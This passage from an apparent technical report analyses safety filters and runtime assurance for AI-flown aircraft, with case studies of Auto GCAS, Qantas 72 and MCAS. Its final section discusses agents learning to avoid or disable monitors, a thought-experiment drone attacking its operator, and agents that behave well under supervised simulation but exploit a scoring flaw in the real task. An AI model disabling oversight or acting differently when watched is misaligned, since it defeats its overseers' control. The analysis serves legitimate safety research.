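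Van Wijk and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the mixture but drops the fixed formula for $\lambda$. At each moment, a computer calculates the smallest share for the backup that still satisfies the barrier condition. This removed the oscillation in their simulations, and it needs 24 equations rather than 72. However, it still applies one share to both roll rate and load factor, so an agent that needs correcting in one also loses control of the other. The Guardrails formula has the same limitation.

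The Guardrails team could also have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep enough authority there. That reason would matter less on an uncrewed aircraft flown by an agent.

Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor. An exponential blend tends to do this because it has a long tail. With the invented $\beta$ of 0.02 per metre, the backup already has 1 percent of the control at a margin of 230 metres, and it has half at 35 metres. A larger $\beta$ would shorten the tail and make the change more sudden, until the blend became a switch.

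Finally, the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The article suggests that limits on pitch and angle of attack could help prevent this, but Guardrails had neither. Hard turns slow an aircraft because the drag that comes with lift grows roughly with the square of the lift. At 4 g, this drag is about 16 times as high as in level flight at the same speed. Stall speed also doubles at 4 g, so an aircraft that slows too much in an escape turn may be unable to complete the turn as predicted.

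### A proof about a simplified aircraft

The safety proof covers a highly simplified mathematical model. In the model, the aircraft is a point that always moves in the direction its nose is pointing. Its roll rate and load factor follow their commands after a simple lag, the air is still, and its speed is constant.

Two of these simplifications had visible effects. In the model, load factor obeys

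$$\frac{dN_z}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,(u_z - N_z),$$

where $u_z$ is the command and $\tau$ sets the length of the lag. As $N_z$ approaches the command, its rate of change falls to zero, so it can never overshoot. On the real jet it did. And an aircraft whose speed never changes can't lose speed in a turn, as the X-62A did.

The assumption about the nose could cause a smaller error, because a real jet in level flight points slightly upward. The altitude-hold law from near the start of this report, which Singletary and colleagues give as an example backup, corrects for that upward pitch as if the jet were climbing. If $K_H$ is 0.001 per foot, $K_\theta$ is 0.02 per degree and the nose is 4 degrees up (again, invented values), the aircraft would settle 80 feet below its target altitude. A designer can add a buffer to allow for this, but the proof doesn't include one.

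Singletary and colleagues answer that aerospace engineers routinely design controllers with simplified models. They also cite research showing that safety proved on a simple model can carry over to the full system, and point to drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots that stayed safe under controllers designed this way. They argue that the same results apply to their jet. One of the cited papers, *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024), sets out conditions under which safety carries over and demonstrates this on a simulated drone and a real hopping robot.

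For safe regions of limited size, *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) reduces these conditions to the requirement that the full system settle back onto the simple model's behaviour if a disturbance moves it slightly off. Ames also co-wrote the Guardrails article. The requirement is plausible for roll rate and load factor, because an F-16's flight control system is designed to make both settle at their commanded values, but the Guardrails article doesn't check whether the X-62A meets it. The theorem also guarantees only that some safe region exists around the simple model's safe region, and it could be much smaller than the one the filter relies on.

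The reply therefore works well for the overshoots, which a slightly lower command limit would fix, but it is less convincing on airspeed. An aircraft that slows down in a hard turn may keep slowing until it can't make the predicted turn, rather than departing from the model only briefly. The robots are weak precedents, because a drone or a walking robot can usually stop if it gets into difficulty, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying fast enough to stay up. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to models with uncertain parameters, but a designer still has to know which effects to include.

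The flights are better evidence than the reply, because they show that the simple model was good enough to protect altitude and position when the jet was upright and pulling between about 0.2 and 4 g. But the missile-evading agents that flew the X-62A in 2025 rolled upside down and pushed into negative g, and Guardrails' backup assumes that the aircraft is upright. Agents like these would need a different backup, wider limits and new tests.

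The proof doesn't depend on whether a human or an agent is flying, so there is reason to expect the filter to work with either. But the pilots tested it mainly with sustained pushes, and an agent that changes its commands many times a second could expose delays that a pilot would not. Kohler doesn't say whether the safety rules that the Test Pilot School tried in April 2026 were a version of Guardrails.

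### Switching or blending?

Blending leaves an agent more authority than switching does. Under Guardrails, the pilot could fly along a geofence, keep steering toward it and regain full control by turning away, whereas a safety trip would have ended the run. This makes blending attractive for combat training or crowded airspace, where an aircraft may have to fly close to a boundary for minutes at a time.

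But partial authority isn't always useful. If an agent commands a left roll at 60 degrees per second to get away from a boundary and the backup commands a right roll at the same rate, equal shares cancel the two commands and the aircraft flies straight on, although either turn would have worked. The backup's share then grows until the aircraft turns right. The aircraft stays safe under the model, but it has wasted some of its distance from the boundary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list this kind of cancellation among the drawbacks of blending and warn that a blend may also engage the backup before it is necessary, as Guardrails did near the floor.

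Switching is easier to predict than blending because the aircraft is either following the agent or carrying out a manoeuvre that the crew has practised. Hobbs and colleagues report that people trust an automatic recovery more when it is simple and matches their training. Blending avoids a sudden jolt, but the same stick movement can produce a different response from one moment to the next. It also complicates the problem that the XQ-58A team found with the remote pilot's display. When the agent has 60 percent of the control and the backup has 40, the display cannot name just one of them as flying the aircraft. A safety pilot would need to see the value of $\lambda$, or at least know when it was rising.

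The two methods differ less in how hard they are to prove safe than their supporters suggest. Jäger and colleagues favour switching partly because they consider blends hard to certify, yet the proof for Guardrails takes only a few lines. The disagreement is mostly about what needs proving. That proof shows that the aircraft stays inside the predicted safe set, but it doesn't rule out oscillation, or a mixture that holds the aircraft in an unhelpful state between the agent's goal and the backup's. A certifier would want evidence on those too, and there is more behaviour to examine because the mixture can take any value between two commands. Switching can similarly cause rapid changes between controllers, but a separate release condition can prevent them.

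Jäger and colleagues are promoting their own switching design, which chooses among several backups. It protected a small wheeled robot from a learned controller, and its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average. That shows switching can take very little computing time, but the robot, unlike a jet in flight, can brake to a halt, so it is as weak a precedent for a jet as the ones the Guardrails team cites.

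Both methods depend on the same backup manoeuvre and the same prediction. If the model overestimates how tightly the jet can turn, a switch will act too late, and a blend will give the backup full control too late. The blend still has an advantage, because it has usually begun to turn the aircraft before the predicted margin runs out. A log of $\lambda$ would also be a better record of an agent's behaviour than a count of trips, because it would show how close the agent came to a limit, how long it stayed there and whether it was still steering towards it.

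## Automatic protections that saved aircraft and protections that caused accidents

A safeguard that can take over an aircraft can also fly it badly. If a faulty sensor wrongly showed the jet at the altitude floor, the blended filter in Guardrails would give full control to its escape turn even if the jet were in no danger. Engineers met this problem long before learned agents, in protections they wrote for aircraft with pilots aboard. One of these protections has saved a dozen fighter pilots. Another injured at least 119 people on a Qantas flight in 2008, and a third contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346.

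### Auto GCAS: pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The pilot may be unconscious from high g, disoriented in cloud or busy with something else. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 percent of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98 percent of those.

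The system combines the jet's GPS position with a stored terrain map. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it immediately rolled upright and then pulled up at about 5 g. The system does nothing while that path clears the terrain, even if the jet is pointing at a hillside. Just before the recovery would no longer clear the terrain, the system flies it and then returns control to the pilot. This is the Simplex check with one fixed backup manoeuvre and a human pilot instead of an AI agent.

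Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second, so it descends 125 metres each second. It loses 62 metres during half a second of rolling. A 5 g pull leaves a net acceleration of about 4 g, so by the formula used for the X-62A's recovery, the jet loses about another 213 metres in the pull-up. With a 50-metre buffer, Auto GCAS would act at about 325 metres. A simpler rule, such as pulling up five seconds before impact, would act at 625 metres. If a pilot on an attack run planned to pull out at 400 metres, Auto GCAS would not activate, but the five-second rule would interrupt every run. Engineers call such an unwanted pull-up a nuisance activation. Pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps producing them, and Defence Blog notes that they can override Auto GCAS.

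Waiting so long leaves little room for error. In this dive, an extra half-second of delay would use up more than the whole buffer.

EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes a real recovery over the Pacific in March 2021. An F-22 pilot lost sight of an opponent in a practice dogfight and was soon 42 degrees nose-down at 800 miles per hour. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the jet lost 2,790 feet before levelling out at 1,730 feet. The same pull-up formula gives a loss of about 2,750 feet for a net 4 g pull, so the jet must have begun pulling up almost at once. The F-22's version of the system differs from the F-16's, and in this case it left a far larger margin than in the invented example.

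The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This figure is undated, and it is probably old because the EurAsian Times article from about 2022 gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The count also depends on judging what would have happened without the system. In 2016 a disoriented F-22 pilot was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute when the system sounded a warning at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the water. The pilot recovered without an automatic pull-up. The Air Force Safety Center counts this as a save, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three F-22 cases.

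Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. These tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works once it starts, and the saves are good evidence that it starts when pilots need it. Neither measures how often nuisance activations occur in daily flying. Fighter Sweep interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system, which suggests that the rate is tolerable. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is still expanding and upgrading the system.

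### Qantas Flight 72: a false reading gets through the filter

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped abruptly. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dive to the aircraft's flight control computers, which were responding to a stall that did not exist.

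A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, so the A330's computers push the nose down if this angle of attack gets too high. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, each with its own data unit. Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began to send false values mixed with correct ones and marked the false ones as valid. The true angle was about 2 degrees, but most of the recorded false angles were 50.6 degrees.

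The obvious way to handle one bad sensor out of three is to use the middle value, and the computers did this for most kinds of data. Airbus avoided it here because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the nose. If air met the aircraft from one side, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1. The computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead, limited how fast it could change, and compared all three sensors 25 times a second. The ATSB describes how two spikes got past this filter:

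1. During the first spike, sensor 1 differed too much from the middle value. The computer set aside the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within one second, so the computer did not reject unit 1 for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computer took one new average of sensors 1 and 2, without comparing them with sensor 3 and without limiting the change.
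4. A second spike happened to be present at that moment. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees is about 26 degrees, and the computer used it.

The filter's limit on the rate of change, meant to keep out false readings, then applied again and prolonged the effect of this one by slowing the return to the true value. Stall protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and a second function, which corrects a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back immediately, but the sidestick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

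The computers were designed to drop stall protection when the average reading exceeded 30 degrees, so a somewhat larger error might have done less harm. Sensor 1 would have needed to read about 58 degrees to push the average that high.

Switching to a spare computer did not prevent a second dive, because the spare ran the same algorithm. Each flight control computer had two channels that did the same calculations on slightly different samples. After the first dive, the channels in computer 1 disagreed, and computer 2 took over the elevators. Less than three minutes later, computer 2 pitched the aircraft down again. This time the captain's sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

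The designers had limited the harm a false activation could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, stall protection activated only if a high reading lasted two seconds, but the computers would reject a unit after one second of bad data. The high-speed correction was inactive at landing speeds. Partly because of these limits, the ATSB classed the flaw as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". The flaw had caused one such accident in 28 million flight hours, which was within the permitted rate, though that accident injured more than a hundred people.

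The crew could hardly have foreseen the dive. The A330, like most aircraft, did not display angle of attack, and none of the many messages before the first dive pointed to the flight controls. Airbus issued a new procedure for crews, and when another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, its crew switched off the faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds. That aircraft did not dive, but the procedure may not be the reason. In 2006 the same fault had lasted half an hour without a dive, because the spikes have to be 1.2 seconds apart to cause one. Improving the filter itself was the better repair. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* reports that Qantas's A330s had an improved version by November 2009.

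### MCAS: a small correction without an end

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS operated in manual flight with the flaps up.

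In the version of MCAS that Boeing first delivered, a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate the system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, the stabiliser moved again. Each command moved it by a fixed amount, up to 2.5 degrees, from its current position.

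Small shortfalls in the pilots' corrections could therefore add up. If a pilot reverses 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, five activations leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees too far nose-down, and ten leave it 5 degrees too far.

On October 29, 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesia's official investigation report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that an earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

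A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After the system had activated several times, the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser, and the crew continued the flight, trimming the aircraft by hand. This shows that pilots could recover, but it is weak evidence that they would do so at once. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary of the Indonesian findings lists the missing log entry about this procedure as a contributing factor, because the next crew did not learn what had worked.

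After that crash, the FAA ordered crews to use the cut-out switches if MCAS activated falsely. Four months later, on March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew moved the switches to cut-out. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim while the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that opposing the nose-down movement became harder and finally impossible. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, a sign that the switches were no longer at cut-out. MCAS activated again five seconds later. All 157 people aboard died.

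### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation and rated it "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, act immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume this.

Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other effects of one. In the accidents, these included a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how pilots would respond to such a combination of effects.

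According to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019), the Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. Its simulator tests included neither repeated MCAS activations nor the full 2.5 degrees of movement. A full movement takes about ten seconds, so a pilot who reacted in three would face less than a third of it. The NTSB, however, describes a test that took MCAS to its maximum authority. Whichever account is right, the tests were much easier than the accident flights.

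The FAA's review of the redesign (2020) describes Boeing's changes. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. A new monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down false stabiliser commands. Every 737 MAX now has a working alert for when the two sensors disagree. Previously, the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Boeing also revised the crew procedures and training.

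The main change of principle is the FAA's requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The order issued after the Lion Air crash had relied on the crew carrying out a procedure quickly enough.

### Authority, override and direction

| Protection | Sensors | Authority | Override | What the crew knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
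| Auto GCAS | GPS position and a stored terrain map | The whole aircraft, for a few seconds | A pilot override | Pilots know the system and what its pull-up is for |
| A330 protections, 2008 | Three angle-of-attack sensors, with a flaw in the filter | About 10 degrees of elevator in cruise | None for two or three seconds | No display of angle of attack |
| MCAS, original | One angle-of-attack sensor | Repeated movements without an overall limit | Trim switches, but MCAS returned after five seconds; cut-out switches, which also removed electric trim | No description of MCAS in the manual before the first crash |
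| MCAS, revised | Two angle-of-attack sensors | One movement per event, which the elevator can counter | The control column is enough | A standard alert, new procedures and training |

A protection's authority over the aircraft does not explain how dangerous it was. Auto GCAS can roll a fighter upright and pull 5 g, far more than one MCAS movement could do, but it soon finishes, and a mistaken pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from the ground. MCAS was more dangerous because a mistaken command took the aircraft towards the ground shortly after take-off, and then repeated.

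The number of sensors doesn't explain it either. The A330 was designed to use three sensors and the original MCAS only one, but for one sample the A330's software ignored the comparison between its sensors. Protection against a false reading depends on the rule for combining sensors, and every such rule has drawbacks.

### Missed and false interventions

Suppose each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of reading falsely high and the same chance of reading falsely low, and sensors fail independently. The rule for combining their readings then determines how often a protection acts without cause and how often it fails to act in a real emergency.

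| Rule for acting | False intervention | Missed intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads high | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both of two sensors read high | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Any of three sensors reads high | 1 in 330 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| The middle of three readings is high | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

Compared with relying on one sensor, requiring two to agree makes false interventions a thousand times rarer but doubles the missed ones. This is a worthwhile trade-off for MCAS, because airline pilots rarely fly at the angles of attack where it is useful. Using the middle of three readings makes both errors rarer than with one sensor, provided that the sensors fail independently. Airbus's concern about two sensors on the same side is an example of how that assumption can fail.

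While the A330's automatic stall protection was working, the stall warning sounded only at a high angle of attack, 23 degrees, to avoid false alarms. When the protection was off, any one valid sensor could set off the warning. Airbus accepted more false alarms in that case because a missed warning would be more dangerous. The ATSB's *Stall warnings in high-capacity aircraft* found that about 70 percent of reported stall warnings were genuine and that the rest were problems with the warning system, some of which produced false warnings.

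Costs can be put into the same calculation. If $p$ is the probability that the aircraft will crash without help, $C_m$ the cost of a missed intervention and $C_f$ the cost of a false one, it is worth intervening when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unwanted pull-up, the threshold for $p$ is about one in 1,000. A system that acted that early would interrupt many deliberate dives, and pilots might switch it off. Auto GCAS waits until most pilots who intend to pull up have done so, which means $p$ is high for those who remain. If a false intervention can itself destroy the aircraft, as with the original MCAS, the two errors are equally bad and $p$ has to exceed one half. It is far below one half when one sensor gives a single high reading during a normal climb and the other reads 20 degrees lower.

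### With no pilot aboard

Some false interventions matter less on an uncrewed aircraft. The Qantas dive caused no damage outside the cabin, so with nobody aboard it would have led only to a loss of 690 feet and a fault report. Designers can therefore let a protection act earlier and more roughly, as long as it does not send the aircraft towards the ground, a boundary or another aircraft.

The Qantas captain also saw speed and altitude jumping about on one display, compared it with the first officer's display and the standby instruments, and stopped trusting it. On an uncrewed aircraft, software would have to make such comparisons, and it can make them between different kinds of sensor. For example, if the angle-of-attack sensors read 50 degrees while an airliner is holding its height at 1 g in cruise, the reading must be wrong, because the wings would have stalled at that angle. This kind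 of check would catch a fault that affected all the angle-of-attack sensors at once, but someone has to think of the check in advance.

A remote pilot is a poor substitute for a captain on board. The crews in the 737 MAX accidents could feel the control forces and see the trim wheel turn, and they still had trouble working out what was wrong. A remote pilot gets only the information sent over the radio link, so the FAA's rule against relying on a quick response is even more important when the pilot is remote.

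The learned agent can't take over this job either. Under runtime assurance, the monitor overrides the agent even when the agent is right and a faulty sensor has made the monitor wrong. If the agent could overrule the monitor, the agent would have no effective limit.

This also rules out the easiest response to a sensor disagreement, which is to switch the protection off. Switching it off on the revised 737 MAX leaves a trained pilot flying an aircraft that handles normally in everyday flight, but on an uncrewed jet it leaves the unverified agent in sole control. The designer therefore needs enough independent sensors to keep the monitor working after one fails, a backup that can bring the aircraft home without the failed sensor, or a way to end the flight over empty ground.

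## How training with a cut-off or safety filter changes an agent

In May 2023, Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated drone trained to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator who had the final say on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator when the operator refused permission. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

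The described simulation never took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reports that Colonel Hamilton later said he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, which an Air Force spokesperson also denied. Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story can therefore be judged only as an argument.

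### What the story requires

An agent can learn this behaviour only if its inputs reflect the operator's veto, its actions can affect the veto, and it scores better without the veto. The story also assumes that the drone can fire without explicit approval. If every strike required a "yes", the drone could earn no more points after killing the operator. Awarding points only for approved strikes would have a similar effect.

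The publicly documented flight agents don't meet these conditions. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent had inputs about two aircraft but none about an operator. The X-62A's agents moved the stick, rudder and throttle, while the safety trips and the safety pilot's switch were on separate systems. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes an even simpler agent, which sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 based only on airspeed and engine power. The XQ-58A's agents came closest, because their inputs included the safety limits, but even they could affect a cut-off only by flying towards or away from a limit.

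An agent that loses points for tripping a monitor learns to avoid trips, which is the same as avoiding danger only if the monitor catches everything dangerous. For example, an agent penalised only for hitting the XQ-58A's command limiters would lose no points for building up the oscillations that the limiters let through.

Safety filters that are themselves neural networks may be easier for an agent to get around. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned to defeat such a filter with adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network misjudges. This is the closest real counterpart to Colonel Hamilton's story.

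### Three ways to score a trip

How an agent treats a cut-off depends on what a trip does to its score in training. Suppose an agent can attack a simulated target in a wide pass, which always earns 6 points, or in a low pass, which earns 10. Half of the low passes trip an altitude monitor. The backup controller then pulls the aircraft up, and the run earns only 4 points. Suppose also that the monitor is overcautious, so the aircraft would have completed every low pass safely. Finally, give the agent a switch that disables the monitor, at a cost of 1 point in lost time. (All these figures are invented.)

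With no penalty for a trip, a low pass averages $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$ points. A penalty of 4 points per trip reduces this to 5. If engineers delete the tripped runs from the training data, the average rises to 10 because only the completed passes remain.

| Treatment of a trip | Wide pass | Low pass | Disable the monitor, then low pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Penalty of 4 points | 6 | 5 | 9 |
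| Tripped runs deleted | 6 | 10 | 9 |

Without the switch, the agent chooses the wide pass only if the penalty is more than 2 points. None of the flight agents above had such a switch.

An agent with the switch disables the monitor under either of the first two treatments, and the penalty raises its gain from 2 points to 3. Deleting the tripped runs removes this incentive, because in the remaining data the monitor never loses the agent any points. But the deletion also makes the low pass look better than it is, and would do so even if 99 passes in 100 ended in a trip.

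Suppose the monitor was right, and that without it the aircraft would hit the ground on half of its low passes, losing 50 points each time. A low pass without the monitor is then worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 50 = -20$ on average, so the agent no longer gains by disabling the monitor. But an agent that always trains with the monitor on never crashes, so it never experiences that loss. If tripping the monitor carries no penalty, or if the tripped runs are deleted from the training data, the agent still learns to fly the low pass and depends on the monitor to survive it. In a simulator, engineers can prevent this by letting an interrupted run continue to its crash and training the agent on that outcome too.

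### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that don't teach an agent to avoid or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for the outdoor job to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

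Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take the best available action next, so a forced action doesn't lower the estimate. It learns the same policy it would have learned without interruptions, provided it still gets enough chances to explore. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa's learning rule prevents this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether there is an easy fix for methods that search for a policy directly. One such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was used to train several of the simulated flight agents described below.

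*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the problem. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. A square on the direct route has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the run ends, and a button on a longer route disables the freeze. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the longer one 15 (invented figures), the direct route averages $(40 - 100)/2 = -30$ points and the longer one earns 35.

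Langlois and Everitt trained agents with four methods on this test. Agents trained with Q-learning and a modified Sarsa did not press the button. Those trained with ordinary Sarsa did, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, a method that tries many policies and favours those that score best. The first two methods ignored the freeze, but ignoring changes to an agent's actions was a weakness in another test, where their agents drank whisky that made their later moves erratic.

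In a third test, a supervisor tried out each policy in simulation before allowing it to do the real task. In the real task, a policy earned 2 points for doing the work as intended and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real run, which carried a 3-point penalty. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that worked as intended in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced policies that exploited the flaw in both, which lost points but made the flaw obvious.

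That result is a concern for flight testing because agents have to do well in simulation before they fly. But the policy could learn to behave differently in the two tasks only because its inputs showed which task it was doing and it was rewarded in both. An agent trained entirely in simulation gets no reward from real flights, so it can't learn to behave differently in the same way.

### The 880 agents of 2022

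A larger experiment used tasks closer to flight. Nathaniel Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Runtime assurance enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer.

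Some agents trained with runtime assurance and some without it, and some lost points for breaking a limit or triggering an intervention. The team then tested every agent with runtime assurance on and off. These are the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a Simplex monitor that simulates the backup's path:

| Training | Success with runtime assurance on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|
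| Without runtime assurance, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| Without runtime assurance, penalty for breaking limits | 91% | 93% |
| With runtime assurance, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| With runtime assurance, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |

Hamilton and colleagues interpret the fall from 92 to 34 percent as dependence on runtime assurance, which they write can develop only in agents trained with it. The first row weakens that claim, because those agents trained without runtime assurance and their success rate still fell by 46 points when the team switched it off. Much of the fall in the third row may therefore come from the missing penalty, without which an agent has little reason to learn the speed limit. The agents in the second row learned the limit and docked about equally well with runtime assurance on or off. This fits the paper's broader conclusion that a well-designed reward matters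 more than protection during training.

The penalty for interventions worked much better in three dimensions, where agents docked in 89 percent of runs with runtime assurance and 92 percent without it. It may have been too small to work as well in two dimensions. Each intervention took away 0.001 points and a successful docking earned 1, so an agent lost only about 0.11 points for the 108 interventions in an average run. The team left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

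The type of filter also mattered. When the team removed a filter that makes the smallest possible correction to each command, even penalised agents broke the limits in about 150 steps per run. Agents trained with a switch and a predefined safe region did so in about one step. The team attributes the difference to the switch intervening only at the last moment, which lets the agent gather more varied experience.

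The experiment shows less about learning methods other than PPO. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, which also learns from older runs, hardly ever docked, partly because the reward values were chosen for PPO.

Engineers also have to decide which command to record when a filter intervenes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the executed command to train the critic, the network that estimates future reward. In the 2022 experiment, PPO agents almost never docked when the team recorded the filter's commands as the agent's own. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the recommendation, because the team used the filter's commands to update the policy as well as the critic.

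### Keeping the filter on for good

In several papers since 2025, researchers accept that an agent may depend on its filter, and they keep the filter on after training. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not reduce performance. Their ideal filter blocks a command only if that command would take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. An agent that learns the best policy under this filter, and then runs with the same filter, does as well as the best possible safe policy.

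The mathematics also shows how dependence arises. The agent proposes a command $a$ in state $s$, the filter changes it to $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent receives the reward for the changed command:

$$r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

If a filter reduces every command above 4 g to 4 g, commands of 4, 6 and 9 g all earn the same reward. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer 4 g, and it may learn to command 9 g. It would then fly well with the filter but could break the aircraft without it. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way is not itself guaranteed to stay within the limits the filter enforces.

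Leaving the filter out of training also has drawbacks. In *FAITH* (2026), agents did worse at their task when their training didn't account for the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after training so that robots learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. Agents can also learn to rely less on a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made fewer corrections to a drifting car's planned path as training went on.

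The aircraft studies are all simulations. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) trained agents to follow waypoints while an override kept speed, pitch and altitude within limits. The agents never broke a limit and scored about as well as agents trained by standard methods, even when the override did not minimize its change to the agent's command. This is useful because finding the nearest safe command for an aircraft can take too long in flight.

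*Learning When to Act* (2026) removed runtime assurance and its penalty from the training of a simulated quadrotor, and one measure of the drone's deviation from its target state tripled. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show which helped. The 2022 results suggest the penalty could account for much of the difference.

### Agents frozen before flight

If engineers freeze an agent's weights before take-off, the agent can't learn anything from a cut-off that trips in flight. Orseau and Armstrong point out that even Sarsa causes no difficulty if people start interrupting it only after training. They set out to solve the problem that arises when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

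A filter can change how an aircraft flies even when the agent is no longer learning. Beirami and Islam trained their throttle agent without a filter and added one afterwards. In their hardest test, with sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed, the agent met the speed requirement in 12 of 20 runs without the filter and in 19 with it. In normal conditions, however, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed with the filter, compared with 2.3 seconds without it.

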